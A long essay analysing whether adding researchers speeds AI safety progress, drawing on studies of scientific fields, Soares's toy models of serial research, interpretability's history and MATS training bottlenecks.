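| Quantum computing | 1.37 (1.00 before its breakthroughs) | 2.6 times (2 times before) | 2.4 years |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.5 times | 2 years |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.4 times | 5 years |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.2 times | 4 years |
| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | 1.8 times | 1.4 years |
| Prions | 0.78 | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |

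Four of the six fields therefore had increasing returns, but Bettencourt and colleagues measured returns in papers and did not weight them by importance, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the logarithm. Paper counts can be misleading. Cosmic strings had an α above 1, and physicists were still publishing hundreds of papers a year on them at the time of the study, even though measurements of the early universe's leftover radiation and of distant supernovae already favoured inflation. The fifteenfold rise in AI safety papers between 2022 and 2025 is no better as a measure of progress.

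The exponent is also a doubtful measure of productivity. It compares newcomers with all the papers in a year, including those by people who joined long before, so a field whose older members keep publishing can produce more papers per newcomer even if nobody works any faster. Bird flu research had an exponent below 1 while it was growing fast and showed no sign of levelling off, although Bettencourt and colleagues took such an exponent as a typical sign of closing opportunities and a dying subject.

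Of the six fields, quantum computing is the most interesting comparison for a field without agreed methods. Richard Feynman showed in 1982 how quantum systems could do computation, and David Deutsch proved in 1985 that a quantum computer could in principle model any physical process. The field stayed small until the 1990s, when Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that made the advantages of a quantum computer clear, and experimenters built the first simple implementations. Before these breakthroughs, a tenfold increase in newcomers came with a tenfold increase in papers, while afterwards it came with about a 23-fold increase.

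That fits Kuhn's account, in which researchers get much more done once they have an example of good work to copy. It is evidence that breakthroughs make extra people more productive, but only weak evidence on whether extra people make breakthroughs more likely. Even the effect of breakthroughs on productivity is uncertain. Bettencourt and colleagues date the change to 1994–95, but they note that the higher exponent applies only once about 1,000 new authors were joining each year, so the size of the field might explain it just as well as the algorithms do. They suspected that heavy funding and media attention had raised the exponents for both quantum computing and nanotubes.

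It is hard to tell which side of that threshold AI safety is on. McAleese's estimates imply that safety organisations added about 230 full-time people a year between 2022 and 2025, but far more people than that put their names on safety papers.

### When separate groups join up

Critics of growth in AI safety complain that new researchers do not build on one another's work. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) measured something similar by mapping who wrote papers together. They studied the same six fields, plus superstring theory and cold fusion (the supposed production of nuclear energy at about room temperature).

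At first each field consisted of small groups with no co-authors in common. As a field matured, the groups joined until most authors belonged to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors connected any two people. Cold fusion never formed such a network, although many people worked on it and published hundreds of papers, so growth evidently does not guarantee that a field will become connected. Cold fusion was the only failed field in the study, though, and a connected network may be more a result of success than a cause, since people want to collaborate with those whose methods work.

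Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, estimated how many authors nine fields had when their separate groups joined up. Bird flu had only 18, prions 61, inflation 114, quantum computing 171, cosmic strings 228, string theory 915 and nanotechnology 1,460. Sustainability science, which draws on a very wide range of disciplines, had 6,285. In the fields that came together, doubling the number of authors multiplied the links between authors by 2.1 to 2.6, whereas in cold fusion it only about doubled them.

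These fields are close enough in size to AI safety to be a useful comparison. About 2,300 people wrote on cosmic strings between 1976 and 2005, and about 7,500 on quantum computing between 1967 and 2005. A thousand people would have been more than enough to connect most of the narrower subjects. But AI safety research ranges from studying the insides of neural networks to drafting international agreements, so the field may behave more like sustainability science.

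In Roytburg and Miller's network of safety and ethics authors, chains of up to five steps connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. If nearly all of those pairs belong to one large connected group, it must contain about half of the safety researchers or more, because the pairs within half of a group make up about a quarter of all its pairs. That would put AI safety near the point at which a field comes together, though the estimate is loose because the network uses a broad definition of safety.

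### Too many papers to read

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) expected two problems in a field that publishes more than its members can take in. Overloaded readers and reviewers would judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, so authors would stay close to established work. And if new ideas came too quickly, each would attract only a little local attention, not enough to change the field. They compared this second problem to dropping sand on a pile. One grain falling on a settled pile can start an avalanche across all of it, but grains poured on quickly cause many small slides that interfere with one another.

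To test this, they analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations. They measured a field's size by how many papers it published each year. They also used an index of disruption, which scores a paper above zero if later authors tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
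|---|---|---|---|
| New papers that score above zero for disruption | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers that score in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. Its correlation with the next year's list was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000.

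In small fields, papers that became very highly cited usually took years to do so. For papers published in 1980, the typical time to reach the top 0.1% by citations was about nine years in a field of 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field of 100,000. In the largest fields, a paper seems to become famous at once or not at all, which puts ideas that take time to understand at a disadvantage.

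Large fields also tend to be old, and researchers in an old field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that they cannot directly rule out this explanation. After they controlled for year and subject, a tenfold rise in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. The unadjusted figures, 0.25 and 0.74, imply a rise of nearly 0.25 for each tenfold step, so the controls remove more than half of the apparent effect of size. Some of the effect still seems to be real, because the same electrical engineers cited famous papers slightly more often when their field was larger.

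Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, found a similar pattern when they measured a field's stage by the rise and fall of its share of each year's preprints, instead of by its number of papers. They used 1.45 million preprints and could track this properly for 72 of 175 fields. Papers had two authors on average in a field's first stage and 4.5 in its last. The first-stage papers also mixed more distant subjects and scored highest for disruption. This suggests that a field's age is a large part of the explanation. The disruption scores may be partly an artefact, though, because the first papers in a field have few predecessors for anyone to cite and so tend to look disruptive however original they are.

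Citations are an imperfect guide to whether a field is stuck. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring quantities of protein, yet Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call the field stagnant. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, calls its hypothesis "very plausible" but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning. By the same reasoning, a better monitor for misbehaving agents might spread quickly through a crowded safety field because a company can try it out, while a new argument about superintelligence would spread less easily.

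For AI safety on its own, most of this is a warning about the distant future. ICLR and ICML accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026, at the small end of the range Chu and Evans studied. The field would have to grow at least tenfold before it resembled the fields they worry about. But the two conferences accepted almost 12,000 papers in total, and a safety researcher who wants the attention of machine learning researchers has to compete with all of them. Chu and Evans studied whole disciplines and large subfields, so they could not test whether a small community inside a large discipline escapes the crowding.

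### Soviet mathematicians in America

We can rarely tell from a field's history what the extra people contributed, because so many other things change while it grows. A sudden influx of researchers for unrelated reasons gives much better evidence. The collapse of the Soviet Union caused one in American mathematics, and Borjas and Doran studied its effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*.

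Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and developed their own specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After 1992 more than 1,000 of them emigrated. The 336 who settled in the United States joined about 29,400 mathematicians already active there. These émigrés averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. The new arrivals soon accounted for about 12% of papers in the ten most Soviet fields and less than 4% in the ten most American ones.

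Borjas and Doran scored each American mathematician by how closely their earlier work matched the Soviet specialities, then compared how the output of people with high and low scores changed after 1992. Those with high scores could learn the most from the newcomers but also faced the most competition from them, and on balance their output fell relative to that of people with low scores. A mathematician whose work correlated perfectly with the Soviet pattern published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years the difference was 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Most individual losses were much smaller, because few people were near that extreme. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.63.

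Among the quarter of American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with the émigrés', the number of papers in the top tenth for citations fell by about a fifth. Mathematicians early in their careers were the most likely to stop publishing. Mathematicians who wrote papers with an émigré saw no such fall in their highly cited work, but this may be because the émigrés worked with stronger colleagues.

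For anyone deciding whether a field should grow, total output matters more than who produced it. Borjas and Doran estimated the net change in papers in two ways, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 1992 and 1999, the Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than expected from their earlier careers, and the émigrés added 371, a net loss of 236. For the whole period to 2008, a different method estimated that the Americans fell short by 149 papers and the émigrés added 433, a net gain of 284.

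Borjas and Doran find no evidence of a large increase in American mathematical output. That is correct, but 336 émigrés could hardly have caused one in a community of 29,400. The margin of error on the longer estimate is wide enough that their papers may have added nothing to the total or may all have been net additions. Counts of papers also miss some of the benefits. For example, Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He expected to solve it with a Soviet visitor, whose community had done a great deal of work on such problems.

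Borjas and Doran blame the Americans' losses on a shortage of jobs and attention, rather than a failure to learn from the newcomers. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in the departments that train mathematicians rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990–91 and 1994–95, and federal funding for university mathematics declined slightly during the decade. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for help bringing Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all of them refused. Leading mathematicians also have limited time to read new work. In a comparison of countries, losses were greater where more émigrés had settled, which suggests competition for jobs, and where mathematicians published more in international journals, which suggests competition for space and attention.

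The effect could carry over to AI safety, even though American mathematics was far larger, because the crowding happened within particular specialities. Whether it does depends mainly on funding for new posts. If training programmes produce more graduates for the same number of posts, they will mostly change who gets the posts. If new funders or government institutes create posts as the graduates arrive, the Soviet case is a poor guide. Most newcomers to AI safety are beginners, so they are less likely than the émigrés to displace established researchers, and they will produce less at first.

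### When a leading scientist dies

Newcomers may also stay away because of the people already in charge. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied life science fields in which an eminent researcher had died prematurely (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019). Such deaths have little to do with how the research is going, so a change that follows one probably results from it.

After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated this increase at 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 deaths. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many had not worked in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers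 had kept them out, and that they entered only where people were less hostile to ideas from outside.

An increase of 8.6% is modest, and because the collaborators published less, the field as a whole may not have produced more. Losing an eminent scientist also has costs. Borjas and Doran cite Fabian Waldinger's finding that when scientists left Germany under the Nazis, the doctoral students they left behind suffered, although their former colleagues did not become less productive.

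This finding may apply to AI safety better than the findings about very large fields, since the subfield around one scientist is much smaller than a discipline. AI safety has a few influential researchers and very few large funders, and Hendrycks has accused some of them of steering too many people into mechanistic interpretability. If such barriers exist, recruits with unfamiliar ideas might add more than the same number of recruits who share the leaders' views. The barriers are probably lower than in the life sciences, though, where researchers need laboratories and grants. Anyone can post an argument on LessWrong, although not everyone can get paid to develop it.

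### More researchers for the same gains

Chu and Evans also cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that similar gains now take much more research effort and money than they used to. Bloom and colleagues divided the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of people working to improve it. In their best-known example, engineers kept doubling the density of computer chips at a fairly steady rate, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

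If returns to research are logarithmic, a rapidly growing workforce should produce steady progress. But progress here looks steady only if every doubling counts as the same amount. A recent doubling adds far more transistors than one in the 1970s did, so productivity measured in transistors per researcher would have risen sharply.

The chip industry is also far larger than AI safety, and its engineers have had an agreed goal and a clear measure of success for decades. They were probably running out of easy improvements, while AI safety, a field of a thousand people, may not have found its easy improvements yet. But if Bloom and colleagues are right, the chip industry kept up its pace only because it kept adding people.

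## Can more researchers solve the problem sooner?

Chip engineers had an agreed goal, so a new engineer could help with work that others had begun. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers rarely combine, or "stack", in this way. If they did, a team of highly skilled researchers that grew to four times its size would finish in about a quarter of the time.

Soares was writing about people who can lead research in a promising new direction, not those who make small improvements to existing work. He thought that each such leader who joins the field takes their own path. His examples were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, none of whom seemed to him to speed up the others. A leader sometimes finds one or two people who see the problem in much the same way, and might work about twice as fast with their help and good administrative support.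 Soares had also tried several times to get potential leaders to lead in the same direction, and had failed.

Soares did not blame the researchers. The range of possible approaches is enormous, and he thought most people can make progress only if they have an intuition to follow. Few people have a promising intuition about alignment, and two who do will probably head in different directions. He thought many fields had started this way, with individuals pursuing their own ideas and later generations following whoever found something good. It still worried him, because it meant that finding more leaders would do little to bring a solution sooner.

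### How long the paths are

Soares illustrated the worry with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The field would then get its solution 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join.

In this model, a second leader saves no time, but assistants who double the first leader's speed save 15 years. Even someone who accepts Soares's argument therefore has a reason to recruit people who are willing to work on someone else's idea.

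Soares acknowledged that real paths differ in length and that more leaders would then help a little. Extending his model shows how much. Suppose each path could take anything from 20 to 40 years, with every length equally likely, and that all the leaders start together. If there are n of them and the lengths of their paths are unrelated, the expected time to the first success is

20 + 20/(n + 1) years

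because n random finishing dates divide the 20 uncertain years into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the field only has to wait for the first gap to pass. One leader takes 30 years on average, four take 24 and nineteen take 21. The second leader brings the solution forward by three years and four months, the twentieth by about 17 days.

People who start late help less. Someone who joins a lone leader ten years in brings the expected date of a solution forward by only about five months. This estimate assumes the newcomer starts from nothing, but one of Soares's readers argued that newcomers rarely do, because earlier researchers have mapped the problem and explored some of the dead ends. If ten years of other people's work saves the newcomer ten years, joining late helps as much as starting at the beginning.

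The most important question about extra leaders is whether one of them will finish before a deadline, and average times can also hide this. If dangerous AI systems arrive in 25 years, a lone leader in this model has a 25% chance of finishing in time. With four leaders, the chance that at least one finishes in time is 68%, and with nineteen it is almost certain. But if the systems arrive in 15 years, no number of leaders is enough. Whether extra leaders can help therefore depends on whether there is time to complete the shortest possible path.

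Another reader suggested that success might come at random, with the same chance every year. If one leader would need 30 years on average, n leaders would then need 30/n years, exactly as if they stacked. This is too optimistic, since it makes a leader as likely to succeed in the first month as in the two-hundredth. A compromise is to suppose that every leader needs at least ten years of preparation, after which success comes at random. The expected number of years to the first success depends heavily on which of these assumptions is right:

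| Leaders | Every path takes 30 years | Paths take 20 to 40 years | At least 10 years, then the same chance every year | The same chance every year from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 30 | 21 | 11 | 1.6 |

All four versions assume that every path leads to a solution. Some readers thought it more likely that most paths lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If each path has a 10% chance of working, one leader has a 10% chance of solving the problem, four have 34% and nineteen have 86%. More leaders would then make a solution more likely, even if they hardly changed the date. These figures are optimistic, though, because they assume the paths are independent, and leaders who all share a mistaken assumption will all fail.

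### Work that has to be done in order

Soares gave a second toy model to explain why he cares so much about calendar time. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, all at the same time. The other 100 are in four pieces that each take 25 years because every step depends on the one before.

Forty capable people could finish all of this in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and even 4,000 people could not finish sooner. Soares guessed that in practice only a tenth of researchers would do the job correctly, and only half the time, so the rest of the work would need 720 people instead of 36. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff in 2025, so on these invented figures the field was already close to the size at which adding people stops helping.

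Soares considers theory the most serial work, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it to Albert Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rework the ideas. He adds that a field sometimes has to train a generation of researchers on flawed concepts before anyone can replace those concepts. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among researchers, since many people can make different observations at once.

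Twenty-five years is a strong assumption. The examples of serial depth that Ord knew from business took a couple of years at most. One of Soares's readers thought that intellectually demanding fields usually need 30 or 40 years to mature, and could not think of anyone who had made one mature faster. But quantum computing took only about twelve years to get from Feynman's 1982 work to the algorithms that established the field. Theoretical work can clearly take decades, but there is no good reason to think it always does.

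### How far short of stacking?

Full stacking is also a very high standard. As another reader objected, nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. Economists who study growth have a way to describe partial stacking:

research speed = c × R^λ

R is the number of researchers working at the same time and c is a constant. If λ (lambda) is 1, progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If λ is 0, extra researchers make no difference, as in Soares's 30-year model. In between, they help less than proportionally, which economists call "stepping on toes" because people who work at the same time may duplicate one another's results. λ covers only this effect of working side by side. The full equation has another term for ideas becoming harder to find as knowledge accumulates and easy problems run out.

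*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a λ of 0.75 to estimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. At that value, 100 times as much research effort produces progress about 30 times as fast. Four times as many researchers would work 2.8 times as fast and finish a 30-year job in under 11 years. But four leaders on paths of 20 to 40 years finish only 1.25 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.16.

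Whether growth can bring a solution much sooner depends largely on which of these values is nearer the truth, and the evidence for 0.75 is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it conservative and cite the research on chips and other technologies described in the previous section. But in their 2017 working paper on that research, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues used a λ of 1 for their main results and tried 0.75 only to check that their conclusions did not depend on that choice. They also wrote that economists had reached no consensus on the value, and mentioned a suggestion that it could be above 1 because researchers help one another.

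Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to measure λ from American productivity between 1948 and 2014. Their best estimate was 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to much better than full stacking. The number of researchers and productivity rose together so steadily that the 67 years of data contained about as much information on λ as three independent observations.

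Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, a chess program whose developers run large numbers of test games to find out which changes improve it. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of only 0.08. At that value, four times the input makes progress 1.7 times as fast. But they measured input by the number of tests completed each day, not the number of programmers, so the result is better evidence about the value of extra experiments than of extra people.

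These figures don't transfer easily to alignment. The growth models describe whole economies or industries, where many improvements add up, whereas Soares's leaders each pursue a complete solution and only one needs to succeed. λ could also be higher for a field that grows by 20 or 30% a year than for one that tries to quadruple at once, because, as Bloom and colleagues point out, doubling research within a year should cause more duplication than doubling it gradually.

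*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) attributes a substantial part of the historical fall in research productivity to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ would be closer to 1 for AI systems doing research, since their ability need not fall as their numbers rise. That adjustment doesn't apply to human researchers. If a field expands by accepting weaker candidates, four times as many researchers will do less than four times as much good work, even if they never duplicate each other's work.

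The equation also sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up the work. With λ at 0.75, ten thousand times as many researchers would finish a 30-year job in eleven days. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), he gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

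Trammell proposes that the tools and coordination methods a field has at a given time limit how much research effort it can use. This is similar to Soares's point about serial work, but Trammell expects that people can raise the limit. For example, a good simulator lets engineers run tests in parallel that they would otherwise have to run one at a time, and a faster chip shortens each experiment. The LessWrong thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks what the equivalent would be for alignment theory.

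Trammell also thinks a shortage of researchers has usually slowed technology more than this limit has. If that is true of AI safety, a field of about a thousand people still has plenty of room to grow. But his argument is about the enormous numbers of AI researchers that developers may one day run, and he says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises.

### What happened in interpretability

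An alignment researcher who replied to Soares in 2023 thought his examples were valid but unrepresentative. Several groups were already working on mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight, and both areas had grown substantially. These areas had clearer methods than the theoretical programmes Soares had in mind, so more people could share the work. The researcher knew that Soares thought less of these areas, so the reply shows only that some alignment work is easy to divide among researchers, not that it will solve the problem.

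The same researcher suspected that leaders who had spent years failing to interest anyone else might have chosen unproductive directions. Some people were also too determined to invent their own strategy. The researcher judged independently which research programmes were plausible, then deferred to others when choosing among them. Another reader blamed incentives, because academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published, while forum users often find it more fun, and more popular, to reinvent an idea in their own terms. If these explanations are right, researchers' failure to build on each other's work is partly a habit they could change.

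Finally, the researcher argued that the work would become easier to divide as AI improved. Once people could experiment on systems that misbehave, they could test theories that had previously depended on one person's intuition, and see more clearly which directions were worth joining. Soares doubts that people would respond so sensibly once such systems exist, and argues that even if many more did turn to alignment, they would have too few years left for the work that has to be done in sequence.

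Interpretability offers the best record of whether groups build on one another's methods. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey traces how a series of researchers dealt with the discovery that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. They had noticed this by 2016. One proposed explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. A 2022 study of small networks examined superposition in depth.

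Researchers then looked for a way to separate the overlapping features, and three papers in 2022 and 2023 adopted sparse dictionary learning, a method already familiar in neuroscience. It describes the network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list, in the hope that each entry stands for one thing. The method had faults, such as a tendency to understate how strongly a feature was active. In 2024 at least four more papers tried to fix such faults. This is a good example of what Soares had found missing, because people who had not coordinated each took up a problem where others had left it.

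By 2025 many of these researchers knew one another's work well enough to plan together. At least 25 of them, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and more than a dozen other organisations, jointly wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which describes what remained to be done.

Yet Sharkey believed that the subfield had entered a crisis that year. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Larger dictionaries split features into smaller ones without reaching any obvious basic unit. Attempts to use the results for practical tasks had mixed success. Sharkey hopes that breaking up a network's parameters, instead of its activity, will avoid these problems, but he says the methods do not yet work well enough to show that it does.

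So the groups worked on the same approach and ran into the same obstacles. That was probably still useful, because they took about three years to find the limits of an approach that one person might have pursued for much longer. But when most people follow one path, a mistake about that path does more harm. Some of Soares's readers cited great projects that had gathered brilliant people around one problem. Another replied that they were remembering the ones that worked, and called Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which also concentrated its efforts on one plan, a total washout. Several others suggested that alignment researchers should spread out first and gather around the best direction once they can recognise it.

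A shared method can also mislead everyone who uses it. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* cites a thought experiment in which scientists study a computer chip as if it were a brain. They disable parts of it and watch what changes, much as interpretability researchers do with neural networks. Engineers fully understand the chip, but this technique reveals none of its structure. Adding more researchers who use the same technique would presumably not help.

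### Explaining ideas or producing results

If researchers can combine their efforts well only once they share some foundations, then how a field acquires those foundations matters. Wentworth, whom Soares cites as a leader with a separate path, recommends that newcomers take separate paths too. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021), he argues that nobody yet has the right way of thinking about the problem, so the field needs people who are not committed to its senior members' plans. He advises newcomers to draw on knowledge that others lack, as he has done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics.

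Such researchers, however, have to explain themselves at length. Wentworth quotes Kuhn's description of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and wrote as much in reply to rival schools as about nature. He argues that alignment researchers are in the same position and need to explain their concepts, tools and strategy in terms that people with quite different ideas can follow. He calls this discussion a necessary step towards a paradigm.

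Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. He argues that a paradigm arises when somebody uses one framework to solve a problem that researchers with other frameworks also consider important, not when people explain their frameworks to one another until they settle on some average. He therefore thinks researchers should talk to one another mainly to learn which problems others consider important, and then work on those problems using their own frameworks. He suggests looking for problems that matter to people as different as Soares, Hendrycks, Christiano, Leike and David Bau, who studies interpretability at Northeastern University.

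Kwa is closer to Kuhn's account of how one school wins over the others. But Wentworth says explanation is necessary but not sufficient, so Kwa and Wentworth disagree less than it first appears. A researcher has to understand a rival framework fairly well to know what its supporters would accept as a solution. This is especially hard in alignment, where Jha and colleagues found that one group's progress can look to another like a step backwards.

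Researchers may also be unable to settle their differences by experiment. *Disagreements about alignment* argues that good frameworks may not emerge without special effort, because alignment may not be a typical science in which ordinary research exposes frameworks that make false predictions. Nobody can yet experiment on systems far more capable than any human, so researchers may need to argue about their assumptions directly.

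If understanding spreads by explanation, the number of pairs of leaders who need to understand each other rises much faster than the number of leaders. Five leaders form ten pairs, while twenty form 190. Wentworth says that experienced researchers already ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because there are too many to read. If foundations instead come from impressive results, growth helps because each new leader might produce one that everyone else could build on.

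That would favour growth if people agreed on what was impressive, but even in interpretability they do not. Some researchers want to judge interpretability work by measurable progress on tasks that matter for safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the work then has to compete with methods that take less effort because they don't look inside the model. The research that survives is the research that scored well, which may not be the research that helped people understand the model. To win over both camps, a researcher would have to explain how some part of a model works and use that explanation to beat the easier methods.

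## What limits how fast the field can take in new researchers?

Newcomers can speed up the work only after somebody has trained and hired them. A common route starts with an introductory course, such as those BlueDot runs, followed by a selective programme and then a job search. Among the selective programmes, ARENA teaches technical skills and MATS offers a mentored research project. The field's growth is limited by whichever stage the fewest people can get through, and that stage differs between people and employers.

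### From application to job

MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, has become very hard to get into. Kidd (2025), who co-directs MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. Selection also takes months. For the programme starting on 19 January 2027, MATS closed applications in early September. Applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advanced in experimental research faced further assessments, including a three-to-five-hour coding test. Mentors then reviewed and ranked the remaining candidates.

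Getting into a training programme seems to be the hardest step. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors that lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research. About 80% of recent applicants for this extension received it. According to MATS, 75% of participants from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Kidd earlier reported that 80% of those from before 2025 worked on AI safety, and that 10% had founded organisations or teams.

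These figures don't show how many people MATS brought into the field. It takes about one applicant in 23, so its fellows might well have found safety jobs anyway. Kidd has said the programme aims more to speed up people already heading for the field than to convert others. A fair test would need a comparison group. For example, MATS could admit borderline applicants by lottery and check a few years later how many of those admitted and how many of those rejected were doing safety research. If 75% of those admitted were, compared with 60% of those rejected, the programme would have raised the share by 15 percentage points.

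Surveys of former fellows are also weak evidence because many people don't answer them. For example, 46% of alumni from the first four programmes completed the survey reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024). At that response rate, if 80% of respondents had safety jobs, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% to 91%. Job figures also can't show whether a fellow took a post that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, as some of the Soviet mathematicians in America probably did.

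Individual founders can sometimes say more about what would have happened without a program. Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. This is one person's judgement, but he is better placed than most to make it.

### How many people can the field teach?

Kidd argues that training a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. Much of what newcomers have to learn is hard to write down, so they often need an apprenticeship, but good mentors are scarce.

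A simple calculation shows how this could limit growth. Suppose that a share m of the field mentors newcomers, that each mentor takes n of them a year, and that a share s of the newcomers stays. If nobody leaves the field and nobody enters without a mentor, then

annual growth = m × n × s

Suppose a field has 600 researchers, 10% of them mentor two newcomers each per year, and 40% of the newcomers stay. The 60 mentors teach 120 people, of whom 48 stay, so the field grows by 8% a year. To grow by 21%, McAleese's estimate for technical staff, the field would have to keep 126 newcomers. It would need to teach 315 people, which takes 158 mentors, or about a quarter of the field. If 5% of researchers also left each year, about a third would have to mentor to reach the same growth.

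The figures in this example are invented, and those from MATS are more encouraging. Its 100 mentors equal a sixth of the 600, although some work on policy and other subjects that McAleese counted separately. Two programmes a year of 120 fellows each, with three quarters staying in the field, would supply 180 people, or 30% of the 600. If half of those people would have joined anyway, the programmes would add only 15%. Kidd estimates that the amount of research talent at work is growing by 25% a year.

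There is no general shortage of willing mentors. Mentor applications are growing by 50% a year, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for its winter 2026 programme. Scheduled meetings also take little time. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which for 120 fellows adds up to about three full-time jobs. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly and take over some of the support. Some mentors can take on many fellows. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has had about 60 MATS fellows, and *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* announced a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, from which he would choose a smaller group.

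Most of the difficulty comes later, when an employer has to supervise a beginner for years. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation that hires too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff.

Employers can get around part of this problem by hiring people who already know machine learning. If such recruits need a third as much of a mentor's time, each mentor in the example can take six newcomers instead of two. The same 60 mentors then teach 360 people, 144 of them stay, and the field grows by 24%. Alternatively, the field could raise its growth from 8% to 21% by hiring 78 people who need no mentor.

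AI companies already do something like this. According to the interviews, they mostly have existing engineers build safety measures into products, because these engineers know the company's systems. The growth in safety papers from people outside the safety organisations also suggests that many researchers enter the subject without a fellowship. But technical training doesn't teach someone which safety questions are worth asking, a skill that MATS considers perhaps the most elusive. Technical training helps even less in policy jobs, where employers complained that strong technical candidates did not understand how government works.

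### Who will lead the new teams?

Kidd thinks a shortage of founders and training programmes limits the field's growth more than anything else. He discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. At 25% a year, it would become only six times larger. A founder can create jobs for many researchers, but Kidd argues that researchers get more status and often more pay than founders. He also argues that grant-makers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he founded and runs organisations of this kind.

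Readers of *AI safety undervalues founders* disagreed about whether new organisations are needed. One pointed out that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb a great many people, but thought the consequences would often be bad. Another warned against encouraging beginners to found anything, because founders constantly have to make difficult judgements without a mentor to defer to and may get no clear sign when they are wrong. This reader struggled to think of a successful safety organisation that had no highly experienced co-founder. Someone else asked whether Apollo had one when it started.

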